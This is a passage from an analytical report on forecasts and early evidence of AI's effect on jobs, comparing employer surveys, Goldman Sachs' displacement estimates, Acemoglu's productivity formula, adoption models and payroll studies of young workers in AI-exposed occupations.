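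Consultancies also ask about headcount, but they usually survey whoever agrees to answer rather than a sample designed to represent the economy. McKinsey surveyed almost 2,000 people in 105 countries in mid-2025. Of these, 32% expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce by at least 3% over the following year, 13% expected it to increase the workforce by at least 3%, and 43% expected little or no change.

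| Survey | Who answered | Period | Expected effect of AI on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baslandze and colleagues | 734 US financial executives | 2026 | Under 0.4% fewer jobs |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | Three years | 0.7% fewer jobs |
| McKinsey | Almost 2,000 people in 105 countries | One year | 32% expect cuts of 3% or more, 13% expect growth of 3% or more |
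| World Economic Forum | More than 1,500 large employers | 2027–2032 | 0.4 million more jobs |

Much of the contrast between McKinsey's 32% and the 0.4% fall arises because McKinsey's figure counts companies, not jobs. If every change in McKinsey's survey were exactly 3%, the average would be a fall of about 0.6% in a year. The true average fall could be larger, since some companies may plan much deeper cuts.

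Press reports on the Forum's 2025 edition caused the same confusion. Tech.co used one of its results as a headline, *Within 5 Years, 41% of Companies Will Cut Jobs Due to AI*. The figure is a share of companies, so one that plans to leave a few posts vacant might count as much as one that plans to close a department. Employers in the same survey expected AI to create more jobs than it displaced, and 77% planned to retrain staff.

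Executives also answer differently when they are not asked about their own company. Garduño (2026), in *AI, Talent Trends Define Four Futures of Work by 2030*, reports on another Forum publication in which 54% of executives expected AI to displace existing jobs and 24% expected it to create new ones. AI can do both, so the difference between the percentages is not a net effect on jobs. The figures are better read as a measure of how executives feel about AI.

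The gap between the Forum's small gain and the economists' small loss is harder to explain. The Forum surveys only large companies, which were the ones that expected cuts in the American survey, so its result should be more pessimistic. But it covers many more countries and counts AI's contribution to growing occupations worldwide. The extra room it gives to growing roles may also help explain the gap.

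### What plans reveal

Unlike task ratings, executives' survey answers reflect whether they expect their firm to buy the software, customers to buy more, and managers to cut jobs.

In the American survey, the median large company expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, or about $258 per employee, which is roughly a day's pay for an average American worker. The median small company expected to spend $12,500. Most of the money was for subscriptions, services and training. Companies that had not invested said the technology was immature, their staff lacked training, or they worried about privacy. Spending on this scale does not suggest that firms are on course to automate 27% of working hours by 2030, McKinsey's midpoint, though AI subscriptions are cheap and a small budget can buy a lot of work.

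Surveys can also show which work firms want to change. The financial executives expected the share of their employees in routine clerical jobs to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028. This forecast agrees with the ILO's and the IMF's judgement that clerical work is the most at risk, and it comes from people who decide on staffing. Smaller companies in particular expected to add engineers, data analysts and other technical staff.

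### What plans leave out

Surveys of employers' plans omit companies that do not exist yet. If three people with good AI tools started an accounting firm and took half the clients of an office with ten clerks, the office would lose jobs to AI, but its finance director would not have reported any planned cuts. New firms may also create jobs that no existing company has thought of, so the omission could bias a survey in either direction.

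Managers can plan only for the AI they know about. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and that a quarter did not use it at all. Expectations can also become outdated quickly, as they did for graphic designers. The American survey closed in December 2025, and AI has improved greatly since. Employers can also overestimate the pace of change, as they did in 2020, when they expected machines to take over tasks much faster than happened.

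Executives' answers may also depend on who they think will read them. They may overstate savings from AI to please investors, or understate job cuts to avoid alarming employees. Baslandze and colleagues publish their data without identifying companies, which weakens both motives. Even so, the executives reported larger productivity gains from AI than their own figures for revenue and employment implied. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to improvements in quality and to revenue that companies have yet to receive, but wishful thinking would produce the same gap.

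Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed employees, who predicted that AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, whereas executives forecast a 0.7% fall. The executives' forecast probably deserves more weight because they decide on hiring and cuts, but they may not have told their staff about it.

Some plans are too vague to check against what later happens to employment. Nearly six in ten employers in the Forum's 2027 edition intend to redesign jobs so that people do different tasks, and only a quarter expect to increase permanent hiring. An accounting office that merges ten clerks' jobs into seven would count as redesigning jobs, even though it has cut three of them.

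## Forecasts from past technologies and economic models

Some economists base their forecasts on earlier technologies instead of employers' plans. They measure how many people left their jobs for a given rise in productivity from past technologies, then apply that ratio to the gain they expect from AI. Goldman Sachs now forecasts displacement this way. Other economists estimate the productivity gain itself by modelling how much money AI could save and how quickly firms will adopt it. Their estimates are usually a fraction of the gain Goldman assumes.

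### How Goldman moved from tasks to history

In 2023 Goldman Sachs' economists counted workers as replaced if AI could do at least half of their job, which gave an estimate of 7% of US employment. *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (Goldman Sachs, 2025) summarises an August 2025 analysis by Joseph Briggs, one of those economists, and his colleague Sarah Dong. They examined more than 800 occupations and considered how repetitive the tasks are, how serious an AI's errors would be, how closely the tasks depend on one another, and how much the exposed tasks are worth compared with the wage. They found programmers, accountants, legal assistants and telemarketers among the most at risk, and radiologists, air traffic controllers and clergy among the least.

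Briggs and Dong estimated that AI would displace 6–7% of American workers if firms adopted it widely. Under other assumptions, their estimates ranged from 3% to 14%. If firms across the economy adopted only the uses AI already had in mid-2025, the share would be 2.5%.

In January 2026 they used historical evidence to support the same 6–7%. Edwards (2026), in *'Humans could go the way of horses'*, quotes them as deriving it from a 15% rise in output per hour and the past relationship between such gains and job loss.

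The 15% rise that Goldman's economists expect once firms have fully adopted AI does not come from history. It equals ten years of the 1.5 points of extra annual growth that they forecast in 2023 using exposure scores. The new method therefore probably still takes its most important number from the old one. This may also make the reasoning slightly circular, because the economists reached 1.5 points partly by assuming that AI would displace 7% of workers. Without displacement, they got 1.2 points a year, or 12% over a decade.

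### The arithmetic behind 15 million

In October 2026 Briggs published the fullest version of the historical analysis, of which 赵 gives a detailed account. He first used a statistical model of the whole economy to isolate the productivity gains that came from new technology. This matters because output per hour also rises for other reasons, for example when firms lay off their least productive workers. He then repeated the exercise by industry, with productivity figures that allow for how intensively firms were using their staff and machines. The two approaches gave similar results:

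| Effect of a 1% technology-driven gain in productivity | Whole economy | By industry |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Up 0.3 to 0.4 points, fading after about two years | Up 0.3 to 0.4 points |
| Workers leaving their jobs | Up 0.5 to 0.6 points in total | Up about 0.6 points in total |
| Hiring rate | Down about 0.2 points | Down about 0.2 points |

The forecast multiplies these figures by 15. Between 7.5% and 9% of workers would leave their jobs because of AI, and weaker hiring would reduce employment by another 3%. In a workforce of roughly 167 million, 9% is 15 million people.

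The 9% is therefore the top of the range, and the October note says "up to" 9%. On the bank's podcast in June, Briggs had said "around nine percent". The Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* explains the 15 million figure with a ratio of about half a point, but that ratio would give only 12.5 million.

The main weakness of the method is that it treats AI like earlier technologies. Those mostly took over routine work, and nobody knows whether a 1% productivity gain from AI will end more jobs, fewer or the same number. A survey by Yotzov and colleagues gives the method some support, since executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. That is also half a percentage point of jobs for each 1% gain, although the executives were forecasting the net change in their own staff and Briggs was counting everyone who leaves.

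The McKinsey Global Institute's forecast is similar in size. It projects that 6 million to 16 million Americans, about 7% of workers at the midpoint, may need to change occupation by 2035 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). A clerk who loses her job and becomes a clerk elsewhere would count in Goldman's total but not in McKinsey's.

### Leavers and the unemployed

Briggs's estimate rose from 6–7% to 9% in June 2026, although he still assumed a 15% productivity gain. PYMNTS reported that he had switched from counting the unemployed to counting people leaving their jobs.

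Suppose that new software ends the jobs of ten clerks in January. By June, three have found other work, one has given up looking, and six are still searching. Unemployment statistics include only people without a job who are looking for one, so they would show six people, while a count of departures would show ten. The ratio between Briggs's two measures, roughly 0.35 to 0.55, is about the same as six to ten.

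Departures are the better measure of disruption, but they can overstate the harm because, as 赵 notes, the figures include people who quit, some of whom may have left for better jobs. Lichtenberg points out that Briggs first described the 15 million as workers who would be "reallocated to new positions", while the October note calls them displaced.

The older figure of 6–7% is harder to reconstruct. Multiplying 15 by the effect on unemployment gives 4.5–6%, which is slightly lower, so Briggs and Dong must have used something besides that ratio.

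Goldman's forecast for unemployment is much lower because the bank spreads the gain over ten years. A gain of 1.5% a year would raise the unemployment rate by 0.45 to 0.6 points, which matches the bank's forecasts of half a point in August 2025 and 0.6 points, or one million people, in January. The newer method gives a similar result. If 0.9% of workers lose their jobs each year and each takes a full year to find another, unemployment rises by 0.9 points, which is presumably why Briggs now says "less than one percentage point".

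### Occupations that technology has already hit

As a third test, Briggs looked at 25 occupations that technology had severely affected in the past, including photo processors, film projectionists, typists, travel agents and bookkeepers. On average, these occupations lost about 25% of their jobs in five years, but the losses varied widely. Photo processors lost nearly 60% after digital cameras arrived.

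These occupations shrank mainly because more people left them. The share of workers leaving each year rose in 19 of the 25 occupations, by 3.8 percentage points on average, while the hiring rate fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. Goldman's economists therefore recommend watching layoffs for the first signs of displacement by AI. But so far the weakness has been in hiring. Either AI is affecting jobs differently from earlier technologies, or something else is holding back much of hiring.

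The list also includes bank tellers, displaced by cash machines and mobile banking, although their numbers grew in the first years after cash machines spread. A five-year window starting in the 1990s would therefore have given a misleading picture of the following decades.

### Waiting for a recession

The October analysis also shows that firms automate unevenly over time. Clerks, secretaries, machine operators and other routine workers held a stable share of American employment while the economy was growing, but their share fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterwards. According to Lichtenberg, two other Goldman economists, David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei, had a year earlier cited the common explanation that companies use recessions to reorganise and to lay off people in their less productive areas.

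Briggs estimated that each 1% productivity gain usually raises unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and by another 0.1 to 0.2 points when unemployment is already rising. Among the 25 occupations, each extra point of national unemployment was associated with a further 4% fall in employment over five years. If unemployment rose by three points, the average occupation among them would lose about 37% of its jobs instead of 25%.

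This finding undermines the bank's reassurance about unemployment, which depends on displacement spreading evenly over a decade. If half of the 15 million people lost their jobs in a single two-year recession, 3.75 million would lose them each year, or 2.25% of the workforce. AI alone would then raise unemployment by more than two percentage points even if everyone found work within a year, and in a recession many would not. Briggs acknowledges that a slowdown would probably speed up job losses from AI and so deepen the slowdown.

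The historical pattern has other possible causes. Employers may cut machine operators in a recession because orders have fallen, and then move the work abroad instead of automating it. The evidence also comes from only four recessions, one of which followed a pandemic.

It also makes Goldman's forecast difficult to test. In its outlook for 2027, published in November, the bank predicts no recession and one more year of little hiring and little firing, followed by larger effects from AI. Few layoffs now are consistent with both this forecast and the view of the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology" that will change work slowly. Lichtenberg reports that Narayanan compares work to a sandwich in which the meat shrinks while the bun grows, because people spend less time on the core task and more on checking and supervising. A recession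 in which employers did not cut AI-exposed jobs unusually fast would be strong evidence against Goldman's forecast.

### Whether new work will absorb displaced workers

Briggs does not expect the 15 million to stay out of work. He points out that technological change has created around 85% of the growth in American jobs since 1940. That figure is calculated from the share of today's workers, about 60%, who are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. About 47 million Americans had jobs then, and about 160 million have them now. The 40% in old occupations number 64 million, so those occupations added about 17 million of the 113 million extra jobs, or 15%, and new occupations added the other 85%.

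Crediting technology with all of this new work overstates its role. Goldman's economists mention computing jobs, which now employ more than 6 million people, and another 8–9 million jobs in areas like the gig economy and online retail. But their examples also include nail salons and pet care, which needed no new technology. They count these jobs because technology makes people richer, and richer people pay for more services.

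The speed of job creation matters as much as its source. American employers create about 30 million jobs a year and end about 29 million, a surplus of about a million. Displacement of 15 million workers over ten years would end another 1.5 million jobs a year. Briggs says that creating 5% more jobs would make up for this. Without that increase, the surplus would become a loss of half a million jobs a year.

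The new jobs do not necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. Evan Tylenda, an analyst at Goldman, warned in March that displaced office workers may not suit the jobs most in demand, which range from home care to electrical work. The bank also studied 40 years of data on workers displaced by technology. Fortune (2026) reports that older workers with skills specific to one occupation are most at risk. Displaced workers who took vocational or technical courses within three years of losing their jobs had about two percentage points more wage growth over the next decade, and were ten percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. People who choose to retrain may differ from those who don't, so the courses may explain only part of these differences.

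The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, rejects this assumption. He told Goldman Sachs, on the podcast in which Briggs gave his 9%, that no economic law guarantees that as many jobs will appear as disappear. By his account, new work outpaced automation in the 1950s and 1960s, when wages grew faster than productivity, but has mostly lagged behind automation since the late 1970s. Employment rates and wages dropped for men without college degrees, although total employment kept growing.

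Acemoglu expects a repeat of the later period, this time affecting office workers instead of factory workers. He forecasts a net loss of "less than two to four percent" of American jobs within five years, or at most 3 to 7 million. The jobs he considers most vulnerable, in customer service and back offices, number only 8 or 9 million. He expects larger losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers rather than AI that helps them. A breakthrough in robotics could add far more losses, because physical tasks make up about half of American work by his estimate.

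Briggs and Acemoglu therefore disagree less about how many workers AI will displace than about what happens afterwards. Goldman's figure of 9% over ten years does not subtract new jobs, and Briggs expects no net loss in the long run. Acemoglu's figure already subtracts new jobs, so he is the more pessimistic of the two.

Both assume that people will still be able to do some work better or more cheaply than machines. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses, which had no new work to move into once engines could pull better. Briggs and Dong think this is unlikely to happen to people because such predictions have "a poor track record". But no earlier technology could take over both the old jobs and the new ones, so a ratio drawn from history cannot be used to test whether AI will. Economists examine that possibility in separate models of human-level AI.

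### Acemoglu's formula

Acemoglu's best-known contribution to this debate is about productivity rather than jobs. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024, estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity: the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital together. He relies on a result that economists call Hulten's theorem. If bookkeeping accounts for 1% of the economy and becomes 14% cheaper, the whole economy gains 0.14%. The effect of AI is then the sum of such savings, which he estimates in four steps:

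1. **Exposed tasks.** From the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, he estimates that AI could do or speed up about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages.
2. **Tasks worth automating.** Firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. **Cost savings.** Experiments with early AI tools suggest that they save about 27% of labour costs. Labour is just over half the cost of these tasks, so the total cost falls by about 14.4%.
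4. **The result.** 4.6% × 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.06% a year.

Acemoglu then argued that even this estimate was too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check, and he expects AI to save less on harder ones. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, June 2026) put his estimate at roughly 0.55%.

Goldman's 15% is a gain in output per hour, which usually grows faster than total factor productivity because firms also invest more. If labour earns about 65% of output, Acemoglu's 0.66% gain in total factor productivity corresponds to about 1% more output per hour. Goldman's figure is still about 15 times as high, even though its economists started from a similar share of exposed work (25%, against Acemoglu's 20%). Most of the gap comes from the later steps, in which Acemoglu applies a strict test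 of profitability and a modest saving, while Goldman's economists assume that firms eventually use AI wherever it works.

Acemoglu's forecast for jobs looks large for such a small gain, since by Goldman's ratio a 1% gain would displace only about 0.6% of workers. The large job forecast and the small gain are compatible if AI does many tasks only slightly more cheaply than people. A call centre that installs a system slightly cheaper than its staff cuts as many jobs as one that installs a far cheaper system. But its customers save little, so the rest of the economy gains few jobs.

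### How the inputs have aged

Every input to the formula dates from 2024 or earlier, and some were doubtful from the start. The 23% comes from research by Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision. Firms often have to build these image-interpreting systems at great expense for a single task, whereas a language model that already serves millions of people costs much less to apply to one more task.

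The 20% may be too low as well. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes it to a misreading. Eloundou and colleagues had also scored tasks from 0 to 1 by how much of each AI could do, giving 0.5 to all tasks of which AI could do 50–90%. Acemoglu counted only tasks of which AI could do more than half, and he left these out because he took the score to mean exactly 50%. Arnon includes them and gets 40% of labour income.

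Of Acemoglu's inputs, the estimated saving from AI has probably changed the most. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, compares his inputs with an estimate that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026. The share of wages that AI affects is almost the same in both, at 18–20%. But in the experiments from 2022 and 2023, AI made people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while Anthropic estimated from conversations with its Claude model that people finished tasks 9 to 12 times as fast. Anthropic forecasts 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 points after adjustments.

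Conversations are weaker evidence than experiments, because people bring Claude the tasks it does well and may spend time afterwards correcting the results. Anthropic also sells the product. Even so, a tenfold gain in speed on some tasks would change the formula's result a great deal, as these calculations show:

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Exposed tasks | Share worth automating | Cost saving | Ten-year gain |
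|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| Arnon's exposure | 40% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| Tenfold speed | 20% | 23% | 48% | 2.2% |
| Every exposed task worth automating | 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Tenfold speed, and every exposed task worth automating | 20% | 100% | 48% | 9.6% |

No single correction brings the gain close to Goldman's estimate. The gain in the last row is close, but it assumes that firms automate every exposed task within ten years and do each one ten times as fast.

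The formula also leaves out some ways AI could raise output. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but omits the most important channels. Arnon, who uses the same formula, lists new products, new kinds of task and faster innovation among the things his estimate omits. If AI speeds up research, the gain could be much larger than the total cost savings on today's tasks.

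Economic statistics do not yet settle the disagreement. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found solid growth in output per hour, while total factor productivity, the measure Acemoglu forecasts, had barely grown since a surge after the pandemic. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson saw the first gains from AI in a revision that cut the number of jobs the US added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, because the economy had kept expanding. The article contrasts his view with that of another economist, Torsten Slok, who found no sign of AI in the figures for employment, productivity or inflation.

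### Models with an adoption curve

Acemoglu allows ten years for adoption but does not model its path. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics modelled that path for Cognizant, an IT services company, and describes the method in *The Economic Impact of Generative AI in the US* (2023). Its economists labelled 1,400 O*NET tasks by how far generative AI could automate them in 2023 and in 2032, deferred to Cognizant's experts where they wanted changes, and trained a program to label the other tasks. On tasks it had not seen, the program chose the right category out of five 57–58% of the time. Cognizant sells AI projects, so its experts had some reason to be optimistic.

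For adoption, the economists used the Bass model, which marketing researchers developed to predict sales of new products. It divides buyers into innovators, who act on their own, and imitators, who follow others:

new adopters in a year = (*p* + *q* × *A*) × (1 − *A*)

Here *A* is the share of firms that have adopted the technology, *p* is the strength of innovation and *q* is the strength of imitation. With illustrative values of 0.01 for *p* and 0.4 for *q*, adoption grows by about 3 percentage points a year when 5% of firms have the technology, by 10.5 points when half have it, and by under 4 points when 90% have it. Adoption over time therefore follows an S-shaped curve.

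Oxford Economics set *p* and *q* from the spread of business software in the United States. Its three scenarios start the comparison in 1987, when Microsoft introduced Excel for Windows; in 1990, when the web began; and in 1995, when the internet was reaching the general public. Large firms adopt faster than small ones in all three.

Oxford Economics estimated that generative AI could in theory save 35.5% of marketing managers' hours by 2027. It expected 21.3% of firms in business services and 9.8% in real estate to have adopted the technology by then. Multiplying the theoretical saving by each adoption rate gives a saving of 7.6% of hours in business services and 3.5% in real estate. The managers who remain in business services would each produce 8.2% more, because 1 ÷ (1 − 0.076) = 1.082.

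Adoption seems to have outpaced this curve. By October 2026, according to Goldman's economists, 23% of American establishments had built AI into some of their regular work. That is more than Oxford Economics expected for business services in 2027, although firms that use AI for a few routine tasks may have automated very little.

Oxford Economics also estimated what happens to displaced workers, using a US government survey from 2020. In its central scenario, 11% of them leave the labour market for good. The others take 38 weeks on average to find work and are then 11% less productive than colleagues who were never displaced. If 11% of Goldman's 15 million displaced workers also left for good, about 1.7 million people would never return to work, whereas Briggs expects the labour market to reabsorb everyone.

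Arnon added an adoption rate to Acemoglu's formula. He found that 40–50% of workers typically use a major new technology within ten years of its launch, after which adoption slows. Generative AI was somewhat ahead of that pace, with 26.4% of American workers using it at work in late 2024. He also assumed that the technology would improve, raising labour savings from 25% to 40% over the coming decades and the affected share of the economy from just under 10% to about 15%.

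On these assumptions, AI's contribution to productivity growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then shrinks each year as firms run out of profitable uses. AI raises total factor productivity by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The 2035 figure corresponds to about 2.3% more output per hour. At Goldman's ratio of 0.6, that gain would displace about 1.4% of American workers, or 2.3 million people. Goldman expects 15 million to be displaced over roughly the same ten years.

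## What employment data show so far

Four years after ChatGPT's release, economists can look for AI's effect in payroll records, household surveys and layoff announcements. None of the main studies finds economy-wide job losses from AI. Several find that employers are hiring fewer people in their early twenties for the occupations most exposed to AI, but economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI.

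### Goldman's monthly estimates

Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng estimated in April 2026 that AI had slowed US payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point (Goldman Sachs, *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost*, 2026). According to Fortune, the 16,000 is a net figure, with 25,000 jobs a month lost where AI substitutes for workers and 9,000 gained where it augments them.

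These figures measure the gap between actual job growth and the growth expected without AI, not the number of people who lost their jobs. If an industry would have added 30,000 jobs in a month without AI but added only 14,000, the drag is 16,000 even if nobody was laid off. Peng thinks the true net effect is smaller, because her method largely misses the workers who build data centres and the extra demand from higher productivity.

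In June the bank estimated that 11,000 jobs a month were being lost in industries where AI use is already established, as 卜 reports in *AI就业冲击已初现裂缝*. On the bank's podcast, Joseph Briggs gave a range of 10,000 to 15,000 and said the losses were concentrated in technology, management consulting and graphic design, according to the Miami Herald. Peng compared occupations, while the June estimate covers only certain industries, so the lower figures don't mean that the effect has eased.

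Peng's estimate of 16,000 jobs a month comes to 192,000 a year, or about 0.1% of the workforce. Goldman's forecast of 15 million displaced workers in ten years would require an average of 125,000 a month. An effect of the size Peng estimates is also hard to see in official statistics. In November 2026 American payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, a miss about six times Peng's monthly estimate.

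Goldman Sachs's economists have become more confident that employment data show effects of AI. In March 2026 the bank reported no significant AI-led change in the mix of American jobs, and attributed the hiring slowdown of late 2025 to tariffs and lower immigration. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by late October a Goldman memo described effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services as well as technology.

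### How a layoff comes to be attributed to AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares two figures from Goldman's December tracker. The bank's economists counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and estimated that construction jobs exposed to data centres had risen by 319,000 since 2022.

The first count includes a layoff only if the company announces it and names AI as the reason. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, keeps a similar monthly tally of the reasons employers give for layoffs. Neither count measures whether software now does the work.

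If an accounting office with ten clerks dismisses three and announces that AI has replaced them, the count of job cuts attributed to AI rises by three. If the office instead leaves three posts empty as clerks retire, the count stays the same, although seven clerks remain in both cases. Employers may also cut jobs to pay for AI, whether or not it takes over the work, as Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas has pointed out. An employer whose sales are falling may prefer to attribute its job cuts to AI.

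Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. AI did not get worse at office work over those five months, so the monthly figures do not reflect what it can do. A few very large announcements probably account for much of the May figure. Companies now cite market and economic conditions more often than AI as the reason for this year's cuts.

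The total of 208,000 is about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so AI would account for about 0.3% of them even if every company had given the true reason.

The construction figure is an estimate of how far this kind of employment is above its normal trend, and the jobs end when the buildings are finished. Goldman's estimate was 212,000 in June, so it rose by half in six months. Subtracting the layoffs from it would give a net gain of 111,000 jobs, but that number would mean very little, because it would combine a count of announcements with a deviation from a trend.

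### The workforce as a whole

Researchers at the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale, measure how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most exposed occupations should fall. Writing for Brookings, the researchers reported that the labour market was broadly stable in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but the difference was small and began before AI spread through workplaces, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). In June 2026, Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reported a similar result from the lab's newer data. Highly exposed workers who lost their jobs were not staying unemployed for longer than before.

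Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, reach a similar conclusion from payroll records. The three Stanford economists first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later. Their data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American employees. They followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They divided occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, using the scores that GPT-4 gave in the 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues.

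Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown, but more slowly than elsewhere. Between November 2022 and June 2026, it rose by about 4% in the most exposed group and by about 6% in the whole sample. In July, employment was 0.1% higher than a year earlier in highly exposed occupations and 1.1% higher in the least exposed, according to Richardson in *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update by ADP and Stanford.

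### Young workers in exposed occupations

The difference is much larger among the youngest workers than in the averages. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. If both started at 100, they would now be at 89 and 110. The study's headline result is that the first figure is 19% below the second, which does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

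Comparing the 19% with the 13% in the study's first version exaggerates how fast the gap has grown, because the 13% came from a statistical model that removed shocks affecting whole firms. On the simpler measure the economists now use, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

This finding is compatible with Yale's. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among those exposed workers removes at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, too few to change a country's occupational mix noticeably.

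Employers have mainly hired fewer young people, not dismissed more. Departures have fallen since 2022, and among young workers they fell at least as much in occupations exposed to AI as in others. Workers age out of the 22-to-25 group within four years, so a firm that stops hiring beginners will soon have no workers that young, even if it lays no one off. Statistics on young workers therefore react quickly to a hiring freeze, whatever its cause.

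Workers aged 35 and over seem to suffer most from layoffs, with job searches about five weeks longer, according to findings by Goldman's economists that Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), follows layoffs through claims for unemployment insurance. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues cite their work as suggestive evidence that AI-exposed workers with degrees in California are losing jobs at higher rates. Claims miss most graduates who never found a first job, because a claimant usually needs a record of past work.

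### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

As soon as the first version appeared, critics offered other explanations, including interest rates, over-hiring by technology firms, remote work and distortions left by the pandemic (Fortune, 2026).

Higher interest rates are one possible explanation for the weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI. They make expansion more expensive, and firms that stop expanding hire fewer beginners. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. The timing supports this explanation, since researchers cited by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, say the weaker hiring in the United States and Britain began in 2022, when hardly any firm could have adopted generative AI. But rates have since peaked and come down, and the gap has kept widening.

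Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues left out technology firms, then computer occupations, and the gap between young workers' employment in the most and least exposed occupations hardly changed. They also traced the gap back to 2018 and found that employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall, complete by November 2022, reversed the earlier rise. Over-hiring could explain that part of the fall, but not the 17 points that followed.

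Remote work could reduce junior hiring because beginners are harder to train at a distance. The economists Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work explains much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and his colleagues applied much the same method to payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of young people among new hires. The disagreement seems to come from the different data, and neither side has resolved it.

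The payroll study tests these explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in other respects. The table gives the change in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, for firms in the data since 2018:

| Adjusted for | Relative change, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
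| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, not clearly different from zero |

The most serious problem is separating the effect of AI from that of education. The most exposed occupations employ many graduates, so anything that hurt young graduates after 2022, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, would look like an effect of AI. But AI may hurt graduates because it is good at what universities teach, and adjusting for education would then remove part of the effect the economists want to measure. They treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as the ends of a range. The lower end is probably too low, because exposed occupations in which few workers have degrees also lost young workers, while comparable unexposed ones gained them.

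### Checks in public data

The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so it does not represent the whole country. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only 2 points between the most and least exposed occupations for 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) attribute the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to new population weights in the survey, in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. The discrepancy is still a reason to doubt that the 19% figure holds nationally.

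Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used government records of employment by industry and state. They compared four groups between 2022 and the end of 2025, in the states with the longest records. Their results, converted to percentages, are roughly these (the last figure follows from the others):

| | Most exposed industries | Other industries |
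|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24 | −13% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44 | +2% | +7% |

Exposed industries did worse than others for both age groups, and the gap was much larger for the young. After subtracting the older workers' gap, Meng and Chen find a relative fall of about 16% for the young, close to the payroll study's result. Using a household survey, they found a fall of about 12%, but the estimate shrank to 2% when they weighted every combination of occupation, state and month equally, and they could not distinguish that from zero.

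They then applied the same exposure scores to the years after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, before generative AI existed, and found relative falls of about 15% and 18%. Young people in office industries evidently do badly in any weak labour market.

The comparison does not rule out AI as a cause, though. In the earlier episodes, exposed industries lost workers of all ages, whereas this time older workers kept their jobs. There was also no recession between 2022 and 2025, yet employment of young office workers fell as it would in a recession, and by more than is usual when the economy is growing. The cause may be new, but these data cannot identify it.

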